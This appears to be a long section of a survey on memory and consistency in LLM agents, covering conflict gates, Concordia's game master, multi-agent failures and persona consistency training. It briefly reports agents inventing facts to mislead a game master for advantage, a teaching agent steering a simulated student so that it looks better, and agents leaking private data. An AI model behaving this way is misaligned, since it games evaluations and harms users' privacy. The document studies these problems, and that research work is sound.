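### Conflicts without a single answer

Sometimes the record doesn't show which entry is right, and a gate that must choose one would be guessing. Suppose Caroline's own message gives Sweden and her employer's form gives Germany. She may have lived in both countries, and the form may list her last address.

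Yang, Xu and colleagues published 541 synthetic cases of this sort in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (August 2026). In 227 cases, sources disagree. In 193, a preference depends on a situation that the user's request doesn't specify, and in 121, a person keeps changing a habit, such as a sleep schedule, without settling on one.

Simple rules always produce an answer in these cases, but the evidence doesn't justify it. Choosing the newest entry assumes that the latest habit will last. Always trusting one type of source can mislead, because an official form may be reliable about Caroline's address but not about where she grew up. A majority vote depends on how often each preference happens to come up. When a preference depended on the situation, the vote was tied in 28% of cases, and the lead was at most one entry in 71.5%.

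Existing memory systems often lost part of the conflict before it reached the model. Letta preserved the complete conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, and A-MEM and MemOS in fewer than half. If only the employer's form remains in memory, the agent will confidently answer "Germany" rather than ask, because its memory no longer contains the conflict.

Even with all the evidence, the models were better at describing a conflict than at asking the question that would resolve it. The best of the five scored below 15 out of 20. Yang and colleagues therefore have the model first choose one of six actions: answer, give a conditional answer, ask the user, verify the information, postpone the decision, or suggest a trial the user can reverse. This made the responses' confidence fit the evidence better with all three models tested, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers covered fewer of the relevant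 points. The scoring suits this method because it explicitly rewards caution and good questions.

### MOSAIC's check for conflicts

*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a system that stores an agent's memories as a network of linked entries. When the claim about Germany arrives, MOSAIC retrieves the entries closest to it in meaning and uses a model to check whether the claim contradicts any of them. If it does, MOSAIC can replace Sweden with Germany, reject Germany, or flag both for a person to review, depending on which entry has the stronger evidence.

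To test MOSAIC and six other memory systems, researchers planted 50 errors in medical guidelines on high blood pressure, such as changing the target from below 130/80 to below 160/100. MOSAIC detected 33 errors, while none of the other systems detected more than seven. However, MOSAIC ran on a newer model, Qwen3.5-Plus, and the others ran on GPT-4o, so the model may explain some of the difference. The test also counted only the planted errors that each system found, so a system would not have lost points for flagging many correct statements.

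About 60% of the missed errors conflicted with an entry that was too far away in the network for MOSAIC to retrieve. For instance, the claim about Germany might conflict with an entry stating that Caroline had never lived outside Scandinavia before her move, but a search for similar entries could miss that entry. In the other 40%, the model accepted a wrong number because it was plausible.

MOSAIC had mixed results when updating existing memories. On one version of the HaluMem benchmark, it made 55.8% of updates correctly, compared with 62.1% for MemOS. On the version with longer conversations, it made 83.3% correctly, compared with 65.3% for MemOS. MOSAIC also made up information in 2.9% of updates on the first version and 3.9% on the second, while MemOS did so in less than 0.5%.

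### When the first entry is wrong

The gate rejects Germany because it treats the entry about Sweden as correct. If the agent had misread Caroline's first message and stored Germany, the gate would compare her correction, Sweden, with that entry, give it a score near 0 and discard it. Zhang and Li's test couldn't reveal this problem because they had put the true facts into memory first.

MOSAIC can replace an old entry, but the confidence it assigns to a new value depends partly on whether that value agrees with what it has already stored. An early error therefore lowers its confidence in the correction.

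*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem with a made-up company's figure. The memory store began with ten records, nine of them false. At each of 150 steps, a model read eight records chosen at random, answered a question about the figure and added its answer to the store. Without a gate to filter new answers, 39 of 220 runs ended with mostly true records. With a gate that admitted only answers agreeing with the majority, about 99% of the records ended up false for all five models. When only one of the ten original records was false, the gate helped or made no difference.

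This gate is cruder than Zhang and Li's, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that their result applies to better gates. But any gate that checks new entries against earlier ones has the same weakness when the earlier ones are wrong.

Agents can create such errors without anyone planting them. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents playing a game that involved building towers kept text files about what they had learned. One falsely recorded that placing blocks didn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. The agent was among the weakest builders in its group. When the researchers erased the belief from its memory, it built significantly taller towers.

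A filter for duplicates might also discard a correction, because the new entry can be nearly identical to the old one. "Caroline moved from Sweden" differs from "Caroline moved from Germany" by only one word. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test in which such a filter rejected 206 of 400 entries before a separate program could check them for contradictions.

Even storing the correction may not be enough. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026), agents stored a verified correction but kept retrieving entries based on the old answer instead. If the agent had concluded from its first mistake that Caroline speaks German and would enjoy a German film festival, someone would have to correct those conclusions in its memory too.

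Checking facts early helps. Chen and colleagues added 15 verified records to stores that began mostly false. When they added the records at the start, 20% of the stores ended up mostly false, compared with 33% when they spread the records evenly, 40% when they added them at the end, and 47% when they added none. The schedules ranked the same in a larger sample of 220 runs per schedule. Adding one true record to a store of *n* records multiplies the false share by *n*/(*n* + 1), which cuts that share by 9% when there are ten records but only 0.7% when there are 150.

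A gate should also avoid counting the same evidence several times. Three entries that mention Germany may all come from one misread message. In their audit, Liu and Zhao don't treat earlier memories as independent evidence for a claim drawn from the same history. A gate that followed this rule would check Caroline's original message, if the software had kept it. If the message was unclear, the agent could ask her.

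## Concordia and the problem of a shared history

A gate compares a new memory with what one agent has already stored. When several agents take part in the same events, each agent's record can pass this check and still conflict with the others' records. John's and Tom's conflicting accounts of Tom's vote in Smallville could have arisen without a contradiction in either agent's own memory. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that checking each part of a system can't replace checking the whole, because accidents can arise from interactions between parts that all work as designed.

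### How records come to disagree

Suppose Bob is selling a lantern at a market stall. Alice haggles with him while Carol looks at the goods behind his back. All three are agents, and each has its own record.

Each agent sees only part of the scene. Carol doesn't hear the price, and Bob doesn't see what Carol is doing. The agents then summarise what they saw, and their summaries leave out different things. If each summary keeps any given detail with probability *k*, independently of the other, the chance that exactly one of two agents keeps it is

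2 × *k* × (1 − *k*)

With *k* = 0.7, two agents who had seen exactly the same events would have different records of 42% of the details. Even with *k* = 0.9, their records would differ on 18%.

Two agents' accounts of an event can conflict when one of them fills in a detail missing from its record. Bob's summary might mention that Alice wanted the lantern but not that she was short of money. If someone later asks Bob what happened to the lantern, the model may answer that Alice bought it, since conversations like this often end in a sale. That answer contradicts Alice's record, in which she left without it.

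People can settle such a dispute by looking for the lantern, but in a text simulation the lantern is only a phrase in some agents' records. Unless the software also keeps a common record, there is no fact about who has it.

### The game master

Concordia, a library for building simulations, addresses this problem by keeping one central record of the world. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, introduced it in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. They took the idea from tabletop role-playing games like Dungeons & Dragons, in which one player, the game master, describes the world and decides what happens when the others try to do something.

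In Concordia, the game master is a program that combines a language model with ordinary code. The other agents, called players, can only attempt actions. If the model playing Alice writes "Alice buys the lantern", this doesn't make her the owner. The game master has four jobs:

- keep a consistent state of the world
- tell the players what they can observe
- decide what effects their actions have
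- resolve conflicts between actions

Researchers still use the library. The United Nations University (UNU, 2026) has released a web interface for it with 38 templates on subjects such as game theory and cybersecurity.

A player in Concordia has a long-term memory, *m*, of the same kind as Smallville's. It also has components, *z*, which are short texts about one aspect of the player or its situation, such as "Alice is at the market" or "Alice wants a lantern". The game master has components too, but they describe the world. The paper calls both sets *z*, but it is easier to follow the equations with *g* for the game master's:

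- action: aₜ ~ p(· | fᵃ(zₜ))
- component update: zⁱₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | fⁱ(zₜ, mₜ))
- event: eₜ ~ p(· | fᵉ(gₜ), aₜ)
- observation: oʲₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | fᵒ(gₜ₊₁))

Each *f* is a function that arranges its inputs into a prompt, and *t* is the time step. In the first line, the model reads Alice's components and writes what she tries to do. In the second, it rewrites component *i* using her memory and her other components.

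In the third line, the game master prompts the model with the state of the world and Alice's attempt, and the model writes an event statement, which records what actually happened. The game master adds this statement to its memory and updates its components to match. In the fourth line, the model uses the new state to write what player *j* notices. If the game master judges that Bob didn't see an event, Bob gets no observation of it.

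Bob's and Carol's observations therefore come from the same state, but the software generates them separately. As in twenty questions, only details that the software has written down are certain to stay the same. If no component or event statement gives the lantern's colour, Bob's observation could describe it as red and Carol's as green.

The designer can add grounded variables for things that matter to an experiment, such as money, votes or possessions. These are values that a component tracks in code and reports to the game master in words. When a player attempts something that a grounded variable rules out, the game master tells the player that the action was invalid.

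### Ten coins for a lantern

One example supplied with Concordia has players trade magic beans for money. The market stall can work the same way. Bob wants ten coins for the lantern, and Alice offers ten although she has only six. Bob agrees, and in the same time step Carol takes the lantern.

Suppose there is no game master and the software simply stores each agent's account of its own action. Alice reports that she paid for the lantern, Bob that he sold it to her, and Carol that she took it. According to these accounts, both Alice and Carol have the only lantern, and Alice's balance is minus four coins.

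With a game master, the players act in a random order. Suppose Alice goes first. The game master asks what she does, and the model playing her writes that she pays Bob ten coins. The money component finds that she has only six, so the event statement records an offer but no sale. Next, Carol takes the lantern. The game master changes the lantern's owner from Bob to Carol and judges that Bob was too busy with Alice to notice.

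| Agent | Memory without a game master | Memory with a game master |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | I bought Bob's lantern for ten coins. | I offered Bob ten coins but had only six, so there was no sale. |
| Bob | I sold my lantern to Alice for ten coins. | Alice offered ten coins for my lantern but couldn't pay. |
| Carol | I took the lantern from Bob's stall. | I took the lantern while Bob was talking to Alice. |

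The memories on the right still differ, because Bob knows nothing about the theft, but they can all be true together. The game master has also recorded that Carol has the lantern and Alice still has six coins. Before his next turn, Bob can learn from the component for possessions that the lantern is missing. He may then suspect Alice, which would be wrong according to the game master's record.

If Carol had acted first, the lantern would have been gone before Alice made her offer, and the sale would have failed even if Alice had been carrying ten coins. Taking turns settles many conflicts because each player acts on the result of the previous turn. Concordia's first version could also run the turns concurrently, which was much faster. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that this often leads to inconsistencies and tell users to do it at their own risk. For example, Alice's and Carol's turns could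 both start with the lantern on the stall, so both of them would get it.

The second version of Concordia lets designers choose when players act. According to *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025), players can take turns, act simultaneously, as when traders all submit their orders at once, or act whenever they like, as on social media. If two simultaneous actions conflict, such as two players reaching for the same lantern, the designer has to supply a rule for who gets it or leave the outcome to the model.

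Grounding prevents contradictions only in what the designer chose to track. If the simulation tracks coins but not lanterns, the code will stop Alice from overspending, but preventing two people from owning the same lantern depends entirely on the model's reading of earlier events.

### Information that reaches the wrong agent

Agents can also have too much information in common. In a short paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, N'yoma Diamond and Soumya Banerjee simulated how rumours and false information spread among agents. They found that the simulation software sometimes mistakenly gave an agent private information during an interaction, which they call "contextual eavesdropping".

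At the stall, this could happen if the software gave Bob a summary of the scene that mentioned Alice's six coins. Bob might then refuse her offer before she tried to pay. His behaviour would agree with his record, and nothing in his memory would look false. The error would show up only if someone checked how he learned the number and found no event in which anyone told him.

Such a leak can ruin a study of rumours, since it looks the same as a rumour spreading. The Smallville researchers guarded against this by looking for the conversation in which each agent had heard about the party. Diamond and Banerjee's agents were reluctant to pass on false information unless the researchers encouraged it. *I apologize for my actions* (2025), a fuller version of the paper, describes this reluctance as a limitation because it makes the spread of information less lifelike.

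Diamond and Banerjee also report "behavioural poisoning", in which certain statements significantly change an agent's behaviour. They do not describe the effect spreading from one agent's memory to another's, though an agent that stored such a statement and repeated it could presumably affect others.

Concordia can partly prevent players from learning each other's private information. A component can have a partial state for each player, so the location component can give Alice her own location but not Carol's. However, the game master needs every player's location and money to decide what happens, and the same model writes the players' observations. If the prompt for Bob's observation includes how much money Alice has, Concordia relies on the model not to reveal it.

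A careful game master can't stop players from revealing secrets themselves. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) measured how often agents leaked private information on a simulated social network similar to Reddit. They gave each of 2,533 agents about 97 sensitive facts, on subjects such as health and employment. Over 25 simulated days, the agents wrote roughly 111,000 posts and replies, of which around 2,500 (2.3%) leaked something private.

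*Got a Secret?* reports that 12.8% of the replies that followed a leaking message also leaked, eight times the baseline. Leaking may be contagious, since a model that reads a confession is likely to continue in the same style. The subject of the conversation could also explain part of the increase. A thread about mental health encourages disclosures from everyone, and leak rates ranged from 2% to 16% across forums.

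The study also found that agents violated privacy when answering 19.95% of single questions and in 45.3% of longer social exchanges. Instructions to protect private information lowered the rate, but it stayed above 37.8%. After an agent posts a secret, the secret can enter the record of every agent that reads the post, and deleting it from the first agent's memory won't remove it from those records.

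### What goes wrong in teams

Simulations put agents together to see what they do, but companies also build teams of agents to finish a job, such as writing a program. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven systems for building such teams on more than 200 tasks. With six expert annotators, they developed a list of 14 types of failure, then applied it to 1,642 logs of teams at work. These are the shares of all failures for the four types closest to the problem of a shared history:

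| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| An agent's action doesn't match its reasoning | 13.2% |
| An agent loses part of the conversation history | 2.80% |
| An agent ignores what another agent told it | 1.90% |
| An agent withholds information that others need | 0.85% |

The last three add up to 5.55%, less than half the share of mismatches between reasoning and action. If a coding agent reasons that it should wait for a colleague's test results and then submits the program anyway, it already has the right information, so a better shared record would not have stopped it.

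The table probably understates the damage from bad records, though, because it classifies failures by what is visible in the log. An agent that has lost part of its history may repeat finished work or stop too early, and a reader could reasonably classify this as another type of failure. Withheld information is especially hard to spot, because you have to know what the agent knew and who needed it.

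A model judge labelled most of the logs, which makes the small shares uncertain. An error of one percentage point could more than double the 0.85% but would hardly change the 13.2%. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, several judge models compared the same final answers with the correct ones and disagreed about the detailed causes of failure. The teams that Cemri and colleagues studied also ran on models from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the shares may differ for newer teams.

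When agents pass work along a chain, a mistake can go unnoticed. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team in which each agent handed its results to the next, and the final output was a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the team gave a confident answer. All the agents had the same account of the evidence, so comparing their records would not have revealed the mistake.

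Repairing a team of agents requires finding the agent and the step at which things first went wrong. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reviews methods for this and notes that they mainly use logs and don't explicitly account for which agents communicate with which. That information matters when records disagree. If Bob promises a buyer a lantern that is already gone, his own steps look sensible, and whether he is at fault depends on whether anyone could have told him it was gone.

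### When the game master is wrong

The game master is usually a language model, so it can forget events, make them up and contradict itself like any other agent. *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) reports such errors from 200 short Concordia simulations run with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In a typical simulation, one character asks the other, "Can you open the window?" The handle is broken, but possibly only one of them knows this. After the characters choose their actions, the game master writes an event statement and then describes the effects on each character.

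The model also rated how well these effects fitted the original scene on a scale from 1 to 5, and the highest group average was 2.11. Two human annotators checked the ratings, and the model's judgements were closer to theirs than the quality of its own stories would suggest. One cause of the poor fit was the event statement. In one simulation, it left out a character's belief that the other character had noticed his sister. The game master then worked out the effects from that statement, so they no longer fitted the scene. Compaction loses information in the same way, but here the loss was in the record that all the players depend on.

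These results don't show how often a current game master would fail. The scenes were deliberately tricky, since the right action depended on what one character believed about another. The ratings also covered qualities such as insight, so an effect could get a low score for being shallow even if it contradicted nothing.

A player can also mislead the game master, because players write their attempted actions as free text. If Alice writes that she takes four more coins from the spare purse she always carries and pays Bob ten, the model may accept the purse as part of the world. Code that tracks her money would still reject the payment. This matters in contests between agents, where a player could gain by inventing facts. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested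 cooperation in five settings, including haggling and collective action by workers. The game master in that contest both decided what happened and computed the scores, so an agent that was good at such inventions might have had an advantage.

A central record changes what errors look like. Suppose three agents each watch an event, and each has a 10% chance of recording it wrongly, independently of the others. At least one of them will be wrong and at least one right in

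1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 27%

of cases, and this disagreement is a warning that something needs checking. All three will be wrong in only 0.1% of cases. If a game master with the same error rate writes the event and all three agents copy it, they will all be wrong 10% of the time, and they will never disagree. The comparison flatters the separate records, since agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes and rarely see the same things. But it shows why the common record has to be more reliable than the individual ones.

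It is also less clear what counts as an error by the game master. An agent's memory can fail to match what happened, but what happens in a simulation is whatever the game master writes. If it lets Bob accept six coins, he accepted six coins. The game master makes an error when it breaks the designer's rules or contradicts its own earlier statements, for example if it gives the lantern to Carol and later has Bob sell it.

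Code is the easiest way to prevent both kinds of mistake. Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) let designers decide how much to leave to the model, from almost everything to very little. Counting coins in code is simple, but deciding whether Bob noticed the theft takes the kind of judgement people use a language model for.

Concordia also saves the text behind every decision, which makes mistakes easier to trace. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest asking whether an action was reasonable given the components the model had read. If it wasn't, the model is at fault, and if it was, someone should look for the component that supplied bad information. This is the same check as finding out whether Ruth's rule about mornings was in the context when her agent booked the flight.

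### Whether agents should agree

Identical memories would be a fault in a simulation of people. Witnesses to a real theft give different accounts, and Bob is more believable if he blames the wrong person. Diamond and Banerjee found that some invented details made their simulation more realistic, because they filled gaps the designers had left. If Bob can't explain why the lantern is missing and decides he must have left it at home, he is behaving much as a person might.

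Concordia allows players to disagree about past events because each player has its own memory and the game master has a separate one. A disagreement is realistic if Bob is wrong about the theft because he was looking the other way, but not if two calls to the model happened to produce different stories. A researcher can tell these apart by comparing Bob's memory with the observations he received. If he was never told about the theft, his mistake is a realistic part of the simulation. If he was told that Carol took the lantern but his memory says Alice did, the researcher has to decide whether people would misremember in that way or the memory system is at fault.

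How strict the game master should be depends on the simulation's purpose. Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out that rules which bend to make a good story can undermine the physical consistency that a scientific model needs. If Alice runs out of money, a novelist might like her to find a purse in her coat, but an economist studying how people behave in that situation would have to discard the simulation.

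A team of agents with a job to do gains little from realistic misunderstandings. It also usually doesn't need a game master, because the outside world determines what happens. If an agent tries to spend ten euros from an account that holds six, the bank refuses, and everyone concerned needs to learn of the refusal. The software can write each tool call and its result to a common log, which agents can check before relying on a colleague's summary. In AI Village, a link to Heifer International's original email would have made the false claim about the charity easy to check.

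The log alone is too slow to prevent conflicts over scarce resources. Two agents can read that a meeting room is free and each promise it to a customer. The software should let an agent reserve the room in a single step, so that the second request fails and the agent that made it finds out at once.

Letting agents write their own conclusions into a common store is riskier than logging results, because one agent's misreading can then enter every agent's memory. The gates described earlier are a weak defence against this. It is safer to store conclusions separately from logged events and label each with the agent that wrote it. Access also needs limits, because an agent can't reveal information it never received. An agent that negotiates with a supplier may need to know that the budget is €10,000, but an agent that chats with the public doesn't.

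## Simulated speakers who contradict their own profile

A game master can keep track of physical facts, such as who has the lantern, but it doesn't record each agent's opinions on subjects like taxes. Researchers who use agents in place of human volunteers need these opinions to stay the same throughout a study. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025, revised 2026), Mooney, Woldense and colleagues test this with a method called Latent Profiling. They survey each agent alone, let it talk to another agent, and check whether the conversation goes as the two agents' answers predict.

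One agent, playing a man in his thirties from the western United States, rated the statement "Beaches are better than mountains" 5 out of 5. When it discussed the statement with another agent, it said it liked both, but "if I'm bein' honest, the mountains are more my thing".

### A survey, then a conversation

Each agent has a profile with an age group, gender, region, type of area and level of education. The profile leaves out a name, which could have suggested other traits. Most agents also have a line that gives them a mild or strong stance on the topic, such as "You drink Pepsi" or "You like Pepsi and abhor Coca-Cola". There are nine topics, including taxes, immigration and the best season, with 4,800 different agents for each.

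In the survey, the agent rates its agreement with a statement from 1 to 5, and this rating is its preference. It also answers nine yes-or-no questions about how easily other people influence it, and the number of "yes" answers is its openness score. The software then pairs agents with different combinations of answers, and they discuss the statement for up to five turns each. A model judge, Qwen3-32B, reads the last few turns and scores how much the two agree, from 1 to 5.

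Mooney and colleagues took six hypotheses from research on how people discuss issues and persuade each other. They tested nine open-weight models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, three each from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The middle column shows the results for the largest, Gemma-3-12B.

| Hypothesis | Result for Gemma-3-12B | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement falls as preferences diverge | Fell from 3.76 to 1.90 | 5 of 9 |
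| A firm stance unites allies and divides opponents | Agreement rose by 0.48 for allies and 0.20 for opponents | 1 of 9 |
| A shared dislike unites as much as a shared liking | 2.6 for a dislike, 4.8 for a liking | 0 of 9 |
| With equal preferences, the topic makes no difference | Differences of up to 0.71 | 0 of 9 |
| More open pairs agree more | They did | 7 of 9 |
| Among opponents, the least open agree least | They agreed most | 1 of 9 |

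The first and fifth hypotheses describe broad trends, and most models followed them. The other four concern particular kinds of pair. Only two of their 36 results across the nine models were passes, both by models with 8 billion parameters.

The second result is especially odd because two people told to stand firm on opposite sides should agree less, but these agents agreed slightly more. Mooney and colleagues see this as part of a general drift towards agreement, like Isabella's when she took up other residents' interests in Smallville.

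### What the judge counted as agreement

Some of the apparent failures may be the judge's mistakes. In one of the paper's sample conversations, two agents had both rated "Spring is better than Fall" 1. One said fall was the best, and the other said spring was "muddy and full of sneezes". They plainly agreed, but the judge gave them 2 out of 5 on every turn. It also gave a 2 and then three 1s to two agents who both thought immigration harmed the country.

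The judge seems to have scored whether the agents agreed with the statement rather than with each other. Each conversation opens with a question like "Do you think that Spring is better than Fall?", so two agents who share a dislike both answer no. A pair who disliked the statement about beaches talked mostly about how much they loved mountains and got a 4 and three 5s.

This could explain much of the gap between 2.6 and 4.8. It could also explain why the topic mattered, since the differences between topics were largest for pairs with a shared dislike. A handful of examples can't establish how common the error was, but rescoring a sample of these conversations could.

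The openness score is also flawed, because two of its nine questions add a point for answers that suggest the agent is hard to influence. They ask whether the agent is comfortable disagreeing with people and whether it stands firm on well-researched decisions. A stubborn agent that says yes only to these two scores 2, while an agent that says no to everything scores 0. An agent that scores 9 has claimed both to stand firm and to adapt to the majority. The score may partly measure a tendency to say yes. That tendency would also make an agent more agreeable in conversation, so the last two results are hard to interpret.

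The finding about firm stances is less exposed to these problems, though an increase of 0.20 on a five-point scale is small.

### Answers the agents no longer had

During the conversation, an agent's context contained its profile, its stance line if it had one, the instructions and the discussion so far, but not its survey answers. The man who preferred beaches had no stance line, so nothing in his context showed that he had rated them 5.

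He was in the same position as the chatbot that claims to have thought of an object in twenty questions. Suppose that, given his profile, the model prefers beaches 60% of the time and mountains 40% of the time. If the survey and the conversation are independent draws, they will conflict in

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

of cases. The agent contradicts what it said earlier, but it doesn't contradict anything in its context. Latent Profiling therefore mainly tests a model's dispositions, that is, whether a short profile is enough to make it take the same view twice. An agent with a stance line is different because the line is in its context both times. If it changes sides, it has departed from its record.

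The distinction matters for the remedy, though a social scientist may not care about it, since human volunteers remember what they think without a written record. If the survey answers are missing from the prompt, the software can add them. Mooney and colleagues don't report trying this, and it would be the most informative next experiment.

There is some evidence that giving models a person's real starting view helps them simulate that person. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after they read comments from Reddit. Six models then simulated each person. Five of the six showed no significant overall bias in the final views when the context included the person's real starting view, but all six failed when they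 had to invent it from the person's demographics and personality.

Knowing a person's starting view makes their final view much easier to predict, because people often didn't change their minds. Even with the starting view, the models missed the real final view by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. They also changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller steps. Pohl and colleagues warn that such errors can accumulate in a long simulation, because each round starts from the views produced in the previous one.

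### People and larger models

People's opinions don't fully predict what they do either. Someone who hates a tax may still nod politely while a stranger defends it. Mooney and colleagues took their standard from theories about human behaviour and didn't run the experiment on people, so real volunteers might also fail to meet it.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten large models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about their values, then asked them to choose what to do in dilemmas based on Reddit posts. The correlation between stated values and choices was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. Each figure comes from only ten values, so the difference means little. When the same dilemma came up twice, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time.

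By this measure, the models were about as inconsistent as people. But all ten models made nearly identical choices, while some pairs of people made almost opposite choices. This lack of variety may be the bigger problem for someone who wants to simulate a population.

The nine models in Latent Profiling are also small. Studies of larger ones suggest that size alone doesn't make a model's statements about itself reliable. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded how 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, handled 86 everyday tasks. They then compared 23 habits, such as when an agent asks the user questions, with the models' own descriptions. The habits were stable enough that a model was still recognisable from a completely different set of tasks, but the descriptions matched the most common behaviour for about half of the habits.

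In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) found an even weaker link, with an average correlation of 0.09 between how 25 models described themselves and how human raters described their behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded. Contreras wrote the questionnaire specifically for language models, with questions about things like unnecessary refusals, so the weak link can't be explained by the use of human traits like extraversion.

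Both studies concern habits, not opinions, so they don't show how GPT-5.6 would do in Latent Profiling. Contreras also asked every question in a new conversation, so no model could consult its earlier answers.

### Three measures of consistency

The agents in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contradicted their profiles even though the full profile was in the context at every turn. One agent played Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery. When asked about himself, Ethan said he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue.

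Abdulhai and colleagues measure such errors with a model judge, J(x, y), which outputs 1 if text *y* is consistent with text *x* and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the speaker has profile *P* and says *T* lines, r₁ to r_T. The three measures are:

- consistency with the profile: (1/T) × Σₜ J(P, rₜ)
- consistency with earlier lines: (1/(T − 1)) × Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), where *t* runs from 2 to *T* and *i* over all lines before *t*
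- consistency of answers: (1/(T × K)) × Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

The first is the share of lines that fit the profile. The second takes a minimum, so a line scores 0 if it conflicts with even one earlier line. For the third, the judge writes *K* multiple-choice questions about the profile. The correct answer to question *k* is aₖ, and the speaker's answer after line *t* is âₜₖ.

Suppose a simulated student, Mia, has a profile that says she studies biology and avoids parties. She says four things in a conversation:

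| Mia's line | Fits the profile | Fits all earlier lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I haven't been to a party since school. | 1 | – |
| 2. I have a biology exam in May. | 1 | 1 |
| 3. I had a great time at a party last Friday. | 0 | 0 |
| 4. My sister is visiting tomorrow. | 1 | 1 |

Her consistency with the profile is 3/4. Line 3 contradicts line 1, so her consistency with earlier lines is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 2/3. For the third score, suppose the judge asks her after each line what she studies and whether she likes parties. If she gives the wrong answer about parties after lines 3 and 4, six of her eight answers are right, so the score is also 3/4.

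The second measure lowers the score when a line contradicts an earlier one, even if the new line fits the profile. If line 4 were "I never go to parties", it would fit the profile but contradict line 3, and the score would fall to 1/3. The score would also be 1/3 if Mia instead said she couldn't wait for the next party, because that contradicts line 1.

A speaker can also score well on the second measure by building on a false claim. After Ethan claimed to work in search and rescue, he described a dramatic rescue and explained how he had joined the organisation. These lines were all false but fit together well. As conversations grew longer, untrained Llama and Mistral models fitted their profiles less well but became more consistent with their earlier lines. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that the lines that contradicted the profile were consistent with one another.

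Even the first measure missed some of Ethan's inventions. The judge sees each line in isolation, so it accepted his story about joining the organisation as consistent with someone who cares about the environment. Ethan scored 0.6, although all five of his lines relied on the same invented job.

The third measure has the same weakness as the Smallville interviews, because a question about parties reminds the speaker what its profile says about parties.

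### Training a speaker to keep to its profile

Abdulhai and colleagues then used the first measure to train models for three roles:

- a chat partner with a detailed life story
- a student with one of 27 learning styles, such as a preference for stories
- a patient in therapy with one of 100 conditions, such as social anxiety

They had practical reasons for the last two. In earlier research, a teaching agent could readily persuade a simulated student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach, which made the teacher look better than it was. Simulated patients with depression tended to recover after a few kind words. Developers who test a tutor or a therapy program on simulated people like these will overrate it.

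The training started with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate about 39,000 lines of dialogue that three small models had produced. Then came reinforcement learning:

1. The model reads the profile and the conversation so far and writes the character's next line.
2. The judge, a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, compares the line with the profile and scores it.
3. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes lines that scored better than expected more likely and limits how much the model changes in one update.

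The model playing the teacher, therapist or other chat partner stayed the same throughout.

For comparison, Abdulhai and colleagues also tested the original model, the model after imitation alone, and a model that had learned from a fixed set of lines labelled good or bad. The last method is called KTO. These are the average scores for consistency with the profile:

| Role | Original model | Imitation | KTO | PPO |
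|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

The paper's summary reports that the method reduces inconsistency by over 55%. This figure seems to come from the chat partner, whose *consistency* rose by 58.5%, from 0.619 to 0.981. Inconsistency, which is one minus consistency, fell by 95%, from 0.381 to 0.019. It fell by 97% for the student and 72% for the patient, so the summary understates the reduction.

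The chat partner is weak evidence for reinforcement learning, though, because imitation alone had already raised its score to 0.980. Some of the dialogues it imitated came from a Mistral model that scored 0.955 in this role without any training. PPO made a real difference for the student and the patient, where imitation had either failed to help or lowered the score.

The patient was also the hardest role for larger models. An untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored at least 0.94 as a chat partner and as a student, but only 0.64 as a patient, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.46 as a patient. Perhaps the usual training to be cheerful and helpful makes it hard for models to keep playing a patient who is neither.

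The trained patient's score still fell as conversations got longer, from 0.95 at ten lines to 0.88 at sixty. The original model's score fell from 0.74 to 0.57 over the same range.

### The patient who can't improve

A reward for keeping to a profile penalises every departure from it, including those a good therapist is trying to bring about. One of the patients, Henry, is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes and thinks talking about them is a waste of time. In a sample conversation, he brushed off the therapist's first few questions. He then admitted, "I'm afraid of getting exposed, I guess", and worried that people would find out he wasn't as put together as he pretended to be.

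The judge marked this line as inconsistent because its vulnerability didn't fit Henry's reluctance to express emotion. In training, a line like this would earn no reward, so the model would learn to keep joking. A student therapist who practised on the trained Henry would get the same response to a clumsy question as to a good one.

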